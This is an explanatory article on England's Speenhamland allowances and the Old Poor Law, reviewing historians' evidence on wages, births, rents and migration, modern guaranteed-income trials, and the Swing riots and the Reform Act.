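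Karl Polanyi accepted that wages had fallen, but argued that labourers couldn't bargain to stop it because the Combination Acts banned trade unions. Without those laws, he thought, allowances might have raised wages, since a man with a guaranteed income can hold out for better pay. Polanyi was arguing against the free-market economists Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek, who used Speenhamland as proof that state help always backfires. His account has a problem with dates, because Parliament passed the Combination Acts in 1799 and 1800 and repealed them in 1824, while the allowances ran from 1795 to 1834. The labour historian G. D. H. Cole warned him in 1943 that the system was far less widespread than he had assumed, but the manuscript had already gone to the publisher.

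The three accounts imply different remedies. Malthus's implies cutting relief, Marx's implies limiting employers' power over pay, and Polanyi's implies combining relief with unions. All three hold that the system made labourers poorer, as did nearly everyone else for over a century. *The Myth of the Old Poor Law and the Making of the New* (Blaug, 1963) found that authorities on the subject almost unanimously shared this view, but argued that the evidence did not support it.

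### Later political uses

In the 1880s the MP William Rathbone had the House of Commons reprint the 1834 report, and Montague abridged it in *The Old Poor-Law and the New Socialism* as a warning to a new generation of reformers.

The best-known modern case is from the Nixon administration. In April 1969 Daniel Patrick Moynihan, an adviser to the president, was developing the Family Assistance Plan, which would have set a minimum income for poor families. Martin Anderson, who worked for another adviser, circulated a memo on the history of Speenhamland made up of extracts from Polanyi. It suggested that Speenhamland's minimum income had ended up capping wages. Block and Somers relate that Nixon asked Moynihan to check the history, and that Moynihan's staff had to find out what historians then thought. Nixon still proposed the plan that August, so the memo can't have been decisive with him.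 The Senate later defeated the plan.

Anderson and other conservative writers returned to the comparison in attacks on Aid to Families with Dependent Children, the main US cash benefit for poor families, which Congress replaced in 1996. Block and Somers think this helped the reform pass, but they show only that influential people made the comparison, not that it changed votes. A Canadian newspaper brought up Speenhamland in 2000 after Prime Minister Jean Chrétien floated a guaranteed annual income.

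The objection also comes from the left. Rodriguez describes critics who expect income guarantees to multiply badly paid jobs, much as Marx and Engels would have. The argument applies less well to a basic income for people displaced by AI, which, unlike the Berkshire scale, doesn't shrink as earnings rise. If the family in the table had received a flat 3s 6d, a rise in its earnings from 6s to 9s would have lifted its income from 9s 6d to 12s 6d. A wage cut would have reduced its income by the full amount, so it would have had good reason to resist one. The closer modern parallel to the Berkshire scale is means-tested assistance that falls by a pound for every pound earned.

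## Speenhamland in parish records, and modern tests of the same charge

Most charges in the 1834 report concern things that left records, such as wages, baptisms, harvests and rents. In *The Poor Law Report Reexamined*, Blaug (1964) again challenged the accepted view, denying that relief had made labourers less efficient, lowered their wages, raised the birth rate or depressed rents. He called the Old Poor Law "a welfare state in miniature" that dealt with unemployment and very low pay in a region that growth had left behind.

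Blaug mostly compared counties that used the Speenhamland system with counties that did not. But each parish ran its own relief, and neighbouring parishes could follow quite different rules. Later researchers therefore studied individual parishes, and most of their results support Blaug, with the main exception being those on births.

### Three kinds of payment

The schemes that critics lumped together as Speenhamland belonged mostly to different years.

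| Payment | Main period | Who received it | What it might discourage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bread scale | Years of dear bread, 1795 to 1812 | Families whose earnings fell short of the scale | Earning a little more |
| Winter unemployment pay | After 1813 | Men with no farm work | Moving away to find work |
| Child allowance | Widespread by 1824 | Labourers with several young children | Marrying late and having fewer children |

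The bread scale was an emergency measure, and many parishes never used it. Some bought grain for the poor instead, and some farmers sold their workers wheat below the market price. Block and Somers cite a study by the historian Mark Neuman of sixteen parishes in Berkshire itself, none of which used the Speenhamland scale at any time up to 1834.

After 1813 the problem was a shortage of work. Wheat prices collapsed as the war with France ended, wages fell by less, and farmers cut jobs. They cut the most in winter, when threshing machines had also taken over much of the work. Parishes that used a scale in these years did so mainly to set payments to unemployed men. Relief spending was often two or three times higher in winter than in spring or summer.

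Ardleigh in Essex had no scale during the war and adopted one in September 1823, after decades of attacks on the idea. *Welfare Reform, 1834* (Clark and Page, 2008) reports that at least 22 percent of Ardleigh's men aged 15 to 59 drew unemployment pay at some point in 1821. There was usually nothing to earn in January, so the best-known objection to the Berkshire scale hardly applies to much of the relief parishes paid in the 1820s.

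### Did relief make men idle?

In some places the rules gave a father little reason to earn more. Clark and Page studied 261 rural parishes in 1832–33, comparing the wage outside harvest with the income the parish guaranteed a couple with three young children. In 81 parishes the guarantee was at least as high as the wage. At Stradbroke in Suffolk such a family was entitled to 12s 3d a week, while a farm worker earned 8s. At Ash next Sandwich in Kent the guarantee was 9s and the wage 14s 3d, so a father there would have been much better off working.

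Nobody measured how hard men worked, but Block and Somers sensibly argue that large-scale shirking is implausible, because overseers in small villages knew which farms were hiring and were willing to refuse relief.

Block and Somers give more credit to farmers' complaints about men on make-work schemes. One farmer told the Royal Commission that when he complained of bad work, the men replied that if he dismissed them he would have to support them anyway. Block and Somers argue that such men had no real job to lose and no promotion to hope for. They also doubt that poor work spread to regular workers, who could see what unemployment looked like.

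The Commissioners also believed that relief kept surplus workers in villages when they should have left for the towns. If so, villages that lost the most relief after 1834 should have lost people. Clark and Page checked population change between 1831 and 1841 in 6,948 rural parishes. In a simple comparison, parishes with the largest cuts instead grew faster, by 12 percent against 8 percent for the others. This is probably because parishes with plenty of work found relief easier to cut.

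To get round this, Clark and Page used each parish's spending per head before the reform as an instrumental variable, since the new rules hit generous parishes hardest. The relationship between spending cuts and population then almost disappeared. By their best estimate, a cut twice the average size would have reduced a parish's population by 0.7 percent over the decade.

This is hard to reconcile with Boyer's argument that farmers supported winter relief to stop their harvest workers from leaving. If relief had kept men in the villages, more of them should have left when it ended. The two findings are consistent only if farmers replaced the lost relief with higher pay or more winter work.

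### Did it lower wages?

Money wages on farms rose steeply during the war and then fell. The statistician Arthur Bowley's index goes from 53 in 1790 to 105 in 1812, down to 72 in 1824 and up to 79 in 1834. Prices moved so much in these years that the index alone is a poor guide to living standards.

Real wages, which allow for prices, are better evidence. Boyer reports that in fifteen grain-growing southern counties they fell by 19 percent between 1767–70 and 1795, stayed about level until 1824, and by 1832 were about 10 percent above their 1770 level. So nearly all the fall came before the magistrates met at the Pelican Inn, and wages recovered while most southern parishes were still paying child allowances. Wages might have recovered sooner without relief, but relief can't have caused the earlier fall. These are daily wages, so a labourer who had lost ten weeks' work in the winter, or whose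 wife had lost her spinning work, could be poorer in 1832 at the same daily rate.

Comparing parishes at a single date is harder, because low wages push relief up and relief may push wages down. Boyer (1986), in *The Old Poor Law and the Agricultural Labor Market in Southern England*, therefore jointly estimated equations for relief spending, labourers' yearly wage income and unemployment. He found that relief spending depended on a parish's crops, the political power of farmers who hired labour, the distance from London and the amount of cottage industry. He presents the results as strong support for the revisionists and as a rejection of the 1834 report.

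But he also estimated that child allowances reduced a labourer's yearly income from work by £1.28, out of about £28, or roughly 6d a week. The usual allowance was 1s 6d a week for each qualifying child, so a family with at least one such child still gained, while a single man lost the 6d. The report's complaint that workers without children paid for the system therefore has some merit, though the sum was modest.

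Boyer also explains why farmers might have liked the system. Grain farms needed many men at harvest and few in January. Farmers who dominated the parish vestry could lay men off for the winter and leave them to collect relief that shopkeepers and tithe owners helped pay for. Clark and Page (2000) point out in *Is There Profit in Reforming the Poor?* that tithes made up as much as 25 to 40 percent of property income in some parishes. Where the figure was 40 percent, farmers together paid at most 60p of each £1 of relief.

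Farmers' self-interest probably does not fully explain why the south-east spent more on relief. Clark and Page found that the most urban parishes of the south-east, which grain farmers did not run, spent £0.78 per head on relief in 1829–33, against £0.25 in the most urban parishes of the north. They suspect that the south-east had a stronger preference for providing relief, which is close to King's view that the regions had different attitudes to welfare. Farmers' self-interest could still explain why rural parishes in the south-east spent even more, at £1.18 per head.

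### Did it raise the birth rate?

Malthus's charge about births has held up better than the others, although three tests by the historian James Huzel in 1980 all went against it. Huzel followed 22 parishes that abolished allowances, compared 11 Kent parishes that paid them with 18 that did not, and compared 49 Kent parishes with different rules on child allowances. Births and marriages rose in most of the parishes that abolished allowances, and Huzel suggested turning the Malthusian claim "on its head".

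In *Malthus Was Right After All*, Boyer (1989) objects that Huzel did not control for anything else that affects births. A parish might have ended allowances because wages had risen, and higher wages would also have encouraged people to marry. Boyer compared births per 100 families in 1826–30 across 214 parishes in twelve south-eastern counties, using the same unpublished census returns. He controlled for labourers' income, housing, population density, infant deaths, cottage industry and allotments of land.

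Parishes had different rules about when payments began, so Boyer could check whether larger incentives had larger effects. He calculated what an allowance was worth to a family when its first qualifying child was born, assuming births two and a half years apart and payment until the eldest child reached ten.

| Allowance began with | Value at that birth | Share of a year's earnings | Birth rate compared with parishes paying none |
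|---|---|---|---|
| Third child | £17.7 | 63 percent | 25 percent higher |
| Fourth child | £9.4 | 34 percent | 17 percent higher |
| Fifth child or later | Nothing | None | 17 percent higher |

The first two rows are what Malthus would have expected, but the last is hard to explain. A family with five children at that spacing never had five under ten at once, and would have received nothing. If the parish paid until age twelve, the allowance was worth £7.6. Boyer suggests these parishes may have used higher age limits, or that couples spaced their births more closely to qualify, but he had no data to check either. Another possibility is that parishes with many large families were more likely to adopt allowances.

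Boyer tested for this kind of reverse causation and found no sign of it. The test predicted each parish's policy from the other variables, its share of farm workers and its distance from London. The prediction accounted for only about 13 percent of the differences between parishes, so the test could easily have missed a moderate bias. The comparison group was also small, because only about one south-eastern parish in five paid no child allowance in 1832. Boyer did not know the ages of the wives, and a parish with many young couples would have had more births under any rules. A more conventional version of his regression gives effects of about 13, 11 and 9 percent, but he prefers his larger figures because they correct for errors in counting births.

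Boyer then applied his estimates to the whole country and concluded that child allowances had raised the birth rate by 14.2 percent in 1824 and 8.7 percent in 1832. This assumes that families in Lancashire responded as families in Sussex did.

Wrigley and Smith (2019), in *Malthus and the Poor Law*, reach the opposite conclusion from different evidence. They used the 1851 census, the first to break down the population by age, sex and marital status. They compared marriage patterns in counties with many farm labourers and widespread Speenhamland payments with those elsewhere, and concluded that Malthus was mistaken. Marriage is central to his argument because he thought allowances worked mainly by encouraging people to marry early, and the fertility of married couples had changed little over three centuries. However, counties are a coarse unit, and by 1851 only people approaching middle age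 or older could have married under the old system.

A written rule also doesn't show how many families were paid. The University of Cambridge reports that in two Bedfordshire communities studied by the historian Samantha Williams, payments nearly always went to the elderly and single mothers. Blaug calculated that only 0.2 percent of parishes paid anything for a family's first two children, so a couple who married for the payment would usually have had to wait several years for it.

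Child allowances probably raised births somewhat, but by less than Boyer's largest figure. That would not prove Malthus's conclusion, which depended on the extra children pushing down wages and so making labourers poorer. Real wages in the south were rising by the late 1820s.

### Did it reduce output?

Farm output did not collapse. Block and Somers collect estimates that the area under wheat grew by 39 percent between 1801 and 1836, and that yields per acre rose by 15 percent between 1801 and 1831, or by as much as 33 percent between 1790 and 1830. Together these imply that the wheat harvest grew by roughly 60 to 85 percent. The number of men working on farms grew by only about 8 percent between 1811 and 1831. Even the economic historian Gregory Clark, who doubts that these decades saw a farming revolution, accepts that output per worker was constant or rising slightly.

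These figures rule out a collapse in output, but output might have grown even faster if parishes had paid no relief. National totals can't show whether it would have. Clark and Page looked for signs of lost output in land rents.

### The land-rent test

Tenant farmers bid for land according to what they expect to have left after wages, taxes and other costs. If a reform makes farming more profitable, tenants bid up rents and the gain goes to the landowner. Rents can therefore show what relief had been costing.

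Suppose farmers in a parish pay £1,000 a year in rent and £300 in poor rates, and the reform cuts the poor rates by £100. If relief was a pure transfer, the reform only moves £100 from the poor to the farmers, and rents should rise by £100. If relief had also been making men lazy or discouraging landowners from building barns and drains, the reform would bring an additional gain, and rents might rise by £150. Relief would then have had a social cost of 50p for every £1 paid. If rents rise by only £25, the farmers must have spent most of their saving on something else, most likely the higher wages they needed to keep their workers, which would mean relief had partly been subsidising wages.

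On Boyer's account, rents could even fall, because farmers would have to make up all the lost relief in wages while tithe owners and shopkeepers kept their share of the tax saving.

The 1834 Act makes the test possible because it hit some parishes harder than others. Clark and Page collected relief spending for 2,803 parishes and townships. Spending hardly changed in places that had spent less than £0.60 per head before the reform, falling from £0.42 to £0.40. The others cut spending from £1.07 to £0.68. Clark and Page used tax valuations from 1842 for rents after the reform. No parish figures exist for rents before the reform, so they estimated them from 5,739 rentals of individual plots between 1820 and 1834, and ended up with 2,207 parishes to compare.

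Clark and Page estimate that each £1 cut from relief raised rents by about 25p, controlling for population density, farm employment, common land and county, and using the same instrumental variable as in their population test. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 39p to a rise of about 89p. This excludes the rise of more than £1 expected if relief had a social cost, and narrowly excludes the £1 rise expected if it was a pure transfer. They conclude that the relief withdrawn in 1834 had mostly substituted for wages.

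The result depends heavily on the controls. Without them, the estimate is £1.04, almost exactly a pure transfer, and the margin of error reaches £1.60. The estimate with controls is more believable, because high-relief counties grew more grain and their rents may well have moved for other reasons. Still, the evidence is more useful for ruling out the ruinous costs the Commissioners described than for determining whether relief was a transfer or a wage subsidy. In the published version, *Welfare reform, 1834* (2019), Clark and Page again find no evidence of the alleged social costs, and they put total relief at only about 2 percent of national income.

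A method similar to the one in the poor-relief study did find an economic cost in another case, which makes the method more credible when it finds none. In 1836 Parliament changed tithes from a tax on a farm's output to a fixed charge on its land, which removed a penalty on growing more. Clark and Jamelske (2001), in *The Efficiency Gains from Agricultural Land Tax Reform*, found in 5,422 parishes that this raised rents by £0.63 for every £1 of tax collected. The overlap in dates is a small problem for the poor-relief study, because some of the gain from the tithe reform may already have been in the rents of 1842. But if high-relief parishes also paid heavier tithes, this would make the gain from cutting relief look too large, and correcting for it would strengthen Clark and Page's conclusion.

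### Who lost when relief was cut

If farmers raised wages to replace relief, labourers as a group may have lost less than the cuts suggest, but some gained while others lost. On Boyer's estimate, ending child allowances would have raised every labourer's pay by about 6d a week. A single man would have gained that amount, while a family that had been drawing 1s 6d for each of two children would have lost 3s in allowances, several times the rise in pay. *From Allowances to Less Eligibility* (2026), a working paper, calls the reform a "reconfiguration of entitlement" in its subtitle, which fits because the reform moved money between labourers as well as away from them.

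*The new poor law and the health of the population of England and Wales* (2026) estimates that cuts in relief raised mortality among children aged one to four by 8 to 10 percent and reduced rural life expectancy at birth by 2 to 4 percent. The age pattern fits the reformers' policy of reducing allowances for larger families. Blaug suggested in 1963 that generous relief might have kept more infants alive, but Huzel's comparisons in Kent pointed the other way. The newer estimates measure what happened when relief was cut, so they are better evidence about children than comparisons between parishes that also differed in other ways.

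### Did relief feed on itself?

The Commissioners believed that allowances created their own demand, because claimants came to expect more each year. Daniel Baugh's study of more than 700 parishes in Essex, Kent and Sussex, which Block and Somers describe, is hard to reconcile with this. Until 1813 spending rose and fell with the price of wheat, whether or not a parish had a bread scale. Thomas Sokoll found the same in Ardleigh in the years when it had no scale. When wheat became cheaper, spending fell almost at once.

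After 1813 spending on relief rose even though bread was getting cheaper, so the price of wheat can't explain the increase. The increase is consistent with the claim that relief fed its own growth, but unemployment was also much higher. Parishes had also become less generous in at least one respect before Parliament intervened. Boyer reports that about 75 percent of rural parishes paid child allowances in 1824 and only 50 percent in 1832. The figures come from two different surveys, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but any drop is evidence against the claim that relief could only expand.

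### Guaranteed-income trials

Parish records can't show how the same labourer would have behaved with and without relief. Modern researchers can get closer by giving money to people chosen at random and comparing them with similar people who get little or none.

| Trial | Who received money | Payment | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2020–23 | 1,000 adults on low incomes in Texas and Illinois | $1,000 a month for three years | About 1.3 fewer hours a week |
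| Germany, 2021–24 | 122 people aged 21 to 40 living alone | €1,200 a month for three years | No clear change |
| Finland, 2017–18 | 2,000 unemployed people | €560 a month for two years | About six more days of work in the second year |
| Kenya, from 2018 | Adults in whole villages | About $0.75 a day, for up to twelve years | No overall fall, but a move from wage work to self-employment |

The American trial, run by OpenResearch, gives the most support to the old charge. Eva Vivalt, Elizabeth Rhodes and their colleagues reported in 2024 that recipients were about 2 percentage points less likely to be in the labour force than a comparison group who received $50 a month. Excluding the payments, recipients' individual income was about $1,500 a year lower, and their partners also worked somewhat less. Recipients spent much of the freed time on leisure and did not move into noticeably better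 jobs. The lost individual income was only about an eighth of the $12,000 a year they received.

In the German pilot, whose results came out in 2025, people in both groups kept working about 40 hours a week. The trial was small and included only people without children or partners at home, so it could not have detected a modest effect like the American one with much confidence. The Finnish result is also hard to interpret, because the government tightened the rules for unemployed people halfway through and the two groups did not face the same changes.

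None of these payments fell as earnings rose, so none of them tests the most criticized feature of the Berkshire scale. The closest modern test is a set of American experiments between 1968 and 1982 with a negative income tax, which guarantees a minimum income and withdraws part of it as people earn more. Husbands reduced their hours a little, and wives and single mothers reduced theirs more. The withdrawal rates were mostly well below the 100 percent that Berkshire's scale implied, so higher rates might have reduced hours further.

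### What short trials leave out

Someone who will receive money for three years still needs a job in the fourth. Few people would abandon a career on those terms, so a permanent income might reduce work by more than the trials suggest. The trials can also overstate the effect, since people may use a temporary payment to take time off that they would otherwise have taken later.

Alaska has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the dividend had no effect on total employment but increased part-time work. The dividend is usually between $1,000 and $2,000 a year, which is far too little to live on.

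Size is a bigger limitation for the Speenhamland question. A thousand people scattered across two American states cannot change the going wage in either. No employer in Dallas knows which applicants have an extra $1,000 a month, and one who did would still have to compete for them with employers who didn't. The 1834 charge was that farmers across whole villages lowered the wages they paid because everyone's income was guaranteed. The Kenyan trial comes closer because it paid whole villages, but the villages are poor and many villagers work for themselves, so it is a limited guide to what employers in a rich country would do.

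Outside donors also paid for much of this research. A national scheme would need taxes, which would affect work and hiring too, as the poor rate affected landowners in the 1820s. Few trials run long enough to measure effects on births, whereas Boyer compared parishes where child allowances had been normal for a generation.

### Who gains from a wage subsidy

Most of the evidence on whether employers capture support for low-paid workers comes from tax credits, which governments pay to millions of people. The main American one, the Earned Income Tax Credit, tops up the earnings of low-paid workers, mainly parents, and pays nothing to people without work. Because it makes work more rewarding, more people look for jobs, and the extra competition can hold wages down.

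In a 2010 study, Jesse Rothstein simulated this process. Under his preferred assumptions, each $1 of government spending on the credit raised workers' after-tax incomes by only $0.73, and employers gained much of the rest through lower wages. Workers who did not qualify for the credit also lost out, much like the single men in Boyer's parishes. Each $1 spent on a negative income tax raised workers' incomes by $1.39, because some people worked less and employers had to pay the others more. The exact figures depend on how readily people enter work and employers hire, which economists still dispute.

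Andrew Leigh, also in 2010, compared American states with more and less generous credits. He found that a 10 percent more generous credit was associated with wages about 5 percent lower for workers who had not finished high school. That is a large effect, and states that expanded their credits may have differed in other ways. In Britain, Ghazala Azmat found that when employers paid a tax credit through the wage packet, they cut claimants' pay by about 30 percent of the credit, relative to similar colleagues. Employers could see who received the credit, as farmers in a village of a few hundred people usually could.

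Rothstein's comparison gives some support to both Marx and Polanyi. Employers can most easily capture a payment that people get only if they work, while a payment that lets people turn down bad jobs can raise wages. Parish relief in the 1820s had elements of both, with child allowances for men in work and winter pay for men without it. But a man who refused a job could lose his relief, so he had little power to hold out for higher wages. A legal minimum wage limits how far employers can cut pay in response to a subsidy, and Whitbread's failed bill would have let magistrates set one.

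## Poor relief, threshing machines and riots in England

Defenders of the Old Poor Law often argued that it kept the peace. The judge Matthew Hale, in a book published in 1683, warned that where many people are very poor, "the Rich cannot long or safely continue to be wealthy". In 1797 the social investigator Frederick Eden applied the idea to machines. He argued that machines that let a wool-spinner do ten times as much work as before made the country richer, though some people thought them a national misfortune. He said relief could soften the harm to the people they put out of work. If he was right, counties that spent more on relief should have had fewer riots.

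### Relief and food riots

Greif and Iyigun compared each county's poor relief per head in 1685, 1750, 1776, 1784, 1803 and 1815 with its number of food riots from each date to the next, ending in 1830. From 1776, their measure of relief is the whole local tax, only part of which went to the poor. The average county had about eight food riots a decade. In their main estimate, a county that spent £0.29 more per head than another had about four fewer riots a decade, which implies that nearly doubling the average relief of £0.37 would have roughly halved food riots.

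That estimate depends on comparing different periods as well as different counties, and much else changed in England between 1685 and 1830. When Greif and Iyigun compared counties only within the same period, the effect disappeared. It returned in some versions when they dropped the years after 1815. Once they also allowed for permanent differences between counties, two methods designed for event counts still showed a large calming effect, while an ordinary regression showed almost none. Another weakness is that the first period uses relief in 1685 to explain riots as late as 1749.

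Poor relief had its most consistent effect on whether a county had any food riots. Before 1815, an extra £0.29 of relief per head made a county roughly 35 percentage points less likely to have one in a given period. Among counties with riots, relief made no clear difference to the number. Relief may therefore have helped prevent the first riot but done little to contain trouble once it had started.

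The instrumental-variable estimates show a similar calming effect that shrinks over time, though the instruments are weak. Relief may have had less effect on other grievances. In a separate list of protests compiled by the geographer Andrew Charlesworth, Greif and Iyigun found that counties with more relief had more protests about land and enclosure, the conversion of common land into private farms. But these protests averaged less than one per county per period, and the result is clear in only some of the models.

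*Social Institutions, Violence, and Innovations* (2012), an earlier version of the study, also reported that counties with more relief produced more patents and counties with more food riots produced fewer. It argued that relief made innovation safer because displaced workers had less reason to attack it. This is plausible, but a prosperous county could easily have had both more inventors and more money for the poor. The 2013 version leaves out the patent results.

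### Why the effect faded

Greif and Iyigun argue that relief stopped preventing riots in the early nineteenth century partly because the authorities no longer saw it mainly as a way to keep order. By 1817 a parliamentary committee was arguing that relief encouraged the misery it was supposed to cure. But spending had not yet fallen. It was £7.9 million that year, nearly twice the level of 1803.

Their other reason is Malthusian. They find that relief began to speed up population growth at about this time, and more people competing for work and food could have cancelled out relief's calming effect. This probably explains little of the change, because real wages in the south were rising by the late 1820s.

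A simpler explanation is that the main cause of hardship had changed. Relief could calm eighteenth-century crowds who rioted over the price of bread. Once the main problem was a shortage of work, labourers were more likely to protest about wages and machines, and a count of food riots leaves out those protests.

### The threshing machine

In 1830 these grievances produced the largest wave of unrest in English history. It began in Kent in August, peaked in late November and was mostly over by March 1831, with about 3,000 incidents across 45 counties. Labourers burned barns and haystacks, broke machines, demanded money, and sent farmers and clergymen threatening letters signed "Captain Swing", an invented leader whose name may come from the swinging part of a flail.

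Through the winter, labourers threshed grain by hand, beating it loose from the husk with flails, and this work provided up to half of their income in those months. A horse-driven machine made each worker about five times as productive and a water-driven one about ten times, and farmers could employ women and boys to run them. Before 1810 the machines were expensive and unreliable and few farmers bought them, but they spread faster as they improved.

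Nobody kept a list of threshing machines, so Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, searched 118,758 issues of 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to July 1830. They found 549 advertisements, either for farms that came with a threshing machine or from manufacturers naming their customers. They added machines mentioned in official farming surveys, then compared where the machines were with where riots broke out across 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 26.1 percent of parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6 percent of those without one.

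Caprettini and Voth also report winter unemployment of 7.6 percent where machines had spread and 5.5 percent elsewhere, with no difference in summer. Both figures are below the average winter rate of 12.8 percent in parishes with data, so they probably show how much higher unemployment was in winter than in summer. Either way, the difference between places with and without machines appears in the season when men would have been threshing.

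### How many riots did a machine cause?

After allowing for region, population density, farm employment and distance from the first riots, Caprettini and Voth found that each recorded machine was associated with about 0.35 more riots. They also used heavy clay soil as an instrumental variable. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, which English farmers preferred to grow on lighter soil, so parishes on heavy clay had fewer machines for a reason unrelated to how rebellious their labourers were.

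A parish entirely on heavy soil had about 0.033 fewer recorded machines and 0.214 fewer riots than one with no heavy soil. If soil affected riots only through machines, these differences imply about 6.6 riots per machine (calculated from unrounded figures), nearly twenty times the simple estimate.

Caprettini and Voth offer two main reasons for the gap. Farmers who expected trouble may have avoided buying machines, which would make machines look less provocative than they were. Newspaper advertisements also missed most machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had a machine advertised. Many parishes recorded as having no machine therefore had one, which makes parishes with and without machines look more alike.

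But machines missing from the records also inflate the larger estimate of 6.6 riots per machine. If the records include about one machine in nine, then 0.033 recorded machines correspond to about 0.3 real ones, and 0.214 riots divided by 0.3 is about 0.7 riots per real machine, which is much more plausible.

Even this is probably too high. The average parish had 0.062 recorded machines, which at 6.6 riots each would have caused 0.41 riots per parish, but the actual average from all causes was 0.31. Correcting for missing machines doesn't close the gap, because it raises the number of machines by the same proportion as it lowers the effect of each. However, the margin of error is wide, from about 3 to 10 riots per recorded machine. At 3, machines would account for about 60 percent of the riots, which is possible but still a lot.

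Soil may have affected riots through more than threshing machines. Light soil suited wheat, and wheat farms needed many men at harvest but few in winter, so labourers there could have been poorer and angrier even without machines. Caprettini and Voth found no relationship between heavy soil and relief per head, occupations, population density or riots before 1830. This is reassuring, but parishes averaged only 0.07 recorded riots over the seven decades before 1830, too few to reveal a modest difference.

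Another complication is that breaking a machine counts as a riot. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830, which they could do only in parishes that had them. Some of the relationship between machines and riots therefore follows from how riots are defined, although attacking a machine is certainly a response to it.

There is good evidence that threshing machines made riots more likely, but the figure of 6.6 should not be used to predict how much unrest a new technology will cause.

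### Where labourers had other options

Machines caused less unrest where displaced men could find other work. Caprettini and Voth divided parishes in half by their distance from the nearest of 15 manufacturing centres. In the nearer half, the link between machines and riots was a third as strong as in the farther half. The link was also much stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land, on which families had been able to keep a cow or a few sheep.

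Caprettini and Voth treat both results as suggestive, because soil was too weak an instrument within the smaller groups and they had to use simple comparisons. Parishes near industrial towns also differed in other ways, including their farming. Still, the explanation is reasonable, since a man who could walk to a cotton town had a better option than rioting, and farmers who might lose him had a reason to treat him better.

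*The Interaction of Structural Factors and Diffusion in Social Unrest* (Aidt and Leon-Ablan, 2021) found that enclosure by itself had no relationship with the number of riots, but that riots spread more easily into enclosed parishes. Enclosure therefore seems to have made villages more vulnerable to a shock without being enough to start a riot.

It is unclear whether generous relief weakened the effect of machines in the same way. Caprettini and Voth had relief figures for only 1,251 parishes and could not control for discontent with the poor laws. Riots were concentrated in counties such as Sussex, Kent and Wiltshire, in the part of England that spent the most on relief. High spending was therefore not enough to prevent a rising, though it may still have helped, since these counties were also among the poorest.

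Poor relief was itself one of the rioters' grievances. They wanted higher wages, more work, and an end to parishes mixing relief with wages. Some assaulted poor-law officials. When the Royal Commission later asked what had caused the riots, its respondents blamed low wages and unemployment in 300 of 410 cases, and agitators or beer shops in the other 110.

### How the riots spread and ended

Aidt and Leon-Ablan estimate that each riot led to about three more in other parishes. Most labourers travelled no farther than they could walk in two or three hours, so riots spread from village to village. They spread more easily to places with many craftsmen, traders and professionals, who could organise people. But these potential leaders made no difference where there were no riots nearby, which suggests that they could spread unrest but not start it.

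Leon-Ablan, Aidt and Satchell (2021), in *The Social Dynamics of Collective Action*, found that news of the riots travelled through personal and trade contacts rather than newspapers or the transport network. News about repression did not matter, and labourers apparently copied their neighbours without weighing the risk of prison.

Richer parishes had more riots, perhaps because inequality made labourers there angrier or because labourers expected richer farmers to give in. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, but the second resembles Acemoglu and Robinson's warning that concessions can encourage more unrest.

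The authorities were slow to respond. Local magistrates depended on volunteers, many of whom did not want to fight their neighbours, and the riots spread for three months. The Whig government that took office in November 1830 acted more forcefully and sent in troops. By December the authorities had arrested more than 2,000 people. The courts passed 252 death sentences. In *Captain Swing* (1969), the standard history, Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé count 19 executions. The courts commuted the other sentences, mostly to transportation to Australia, and sent nearly 500 rioters there in all.

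It is hard to say how much of the decline was due to force. Riots peaked in late November and fell as the arrests increased, which is consistent with force having worked, but the local evidence is mixed. Aidt and Leon-Ablan found more riots near police forces, and no relationship between the number of riots and distance from a garrison. But riots spread more easily into parishes far from a garrison, so soldiers may have helped contain the unrest even if they did not prevent it.

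Hobsbawm and Rudé conclude that threshing machines did not return on their old scale after the riots, which they regard as a rare success for machine-breakers. If farmers gave up their machines, they removed one cause of the riots while the government was punishing the rioters.

### The riots and the Reform Act

The Whigs wanted to extend the vote to more property owners and give seats to the new industrial cities. In spring 1831 they called an election that was in effect a referendum on their reform bill. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*, counted the Swing riots within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies, most of them market towns surrounded by farmland. They then compared the 1831 results with those of earlier elections to see whether voters who had witnessed the riots turned towards reform.

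The share of seats won by Whigs and their radical allies rose from 42.9 percent in 1830 to 56.6 percent. In the simplest estimate, each riot nearby added 0.47 points to the reformers' share. The average constituency had 9.5 riots nearby, so the riots would account for about 4.5 points of the 13.7-point rise. That is about a third of the rise, though Aidt and Franck describe it as about half.

Comparing similar constituencies with and without riots gives a larger effect of about 11 points. Using walking time from Sevenoaks, the Kent village where they date the first riots, as an instrument gives about 2.5 points per riot, or 24 points in the average constituency. This is more than the whole rise. Taken literally, it means the reformers would have lost seats without the riots, which seems unlikely.

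Two checks support the basic finding. The riots do not predict the result of the 1830 election, which took place before most of them. Riots between 50 and 75 kilometres away made no clear difference in 1831, so voters seem to have reacted to nearby riots.

Rural riots had no measurable influence on how members voted in the Commons in March 1831. But *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* notes that those members had won their seats before the riots, and that most did not live in the places they represented. Their voters saw the fires for themselves. Investors seem to have been frightened too. The same study reports work by Aditya Dasgupta and Daniel Ziblatt showing that yields on British government bonds rose before the reform and fell once it passed.

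Whigs and Tories agreed that unrest should be put down by force and that the poor laws needed reform. The 1832 Reform Act gave the vote to householders in towns whose property was worth £10 a year, and to more tenant farmers in the counties. These were the kinds of people who paid poor rates. The labourers who had rioted did not get the vote. The Parliament elected under the new rules cut relief in 1834.

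So the concession went mainly to people who had not rioted, and the rioters ended up with less support than before. This is consistent with the threat model if the elite mainly fear an alliance between the poor and the middle class. Giving the middle class the vote breaks up that alliance, which makes the poor less dangerous and easier to ignore.

### Resistance to the new Poor Law

The new Poor Law reached the south first. In 1835 crowds in Kent, Bedfordshire and Suffolk attacked officials and workhouses, and the government sent soldiers and London police. Good harvests made the change easier, and the protests stayed local.

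The Act was harder to apply in the industrial north, where the commissioners began work in 1837, as a slump was putting mill workers out of a job. These workers needed small payments for a few weeks until the mills reopened, and no workhouse could have held them all. People with money and influence also opposed the Act. Richard Oastler, a Tory land agent who had campaigned for shorter factory hours, led the opposition with the preacher Joseph Rayner Stephens and John Fielden, a mill owner and MP. Crowds disrupted meetings of the new boards of guardians. Around Todmorden, where Fielden had his mills, the guardians refused to build a workhouse until the 1870s.

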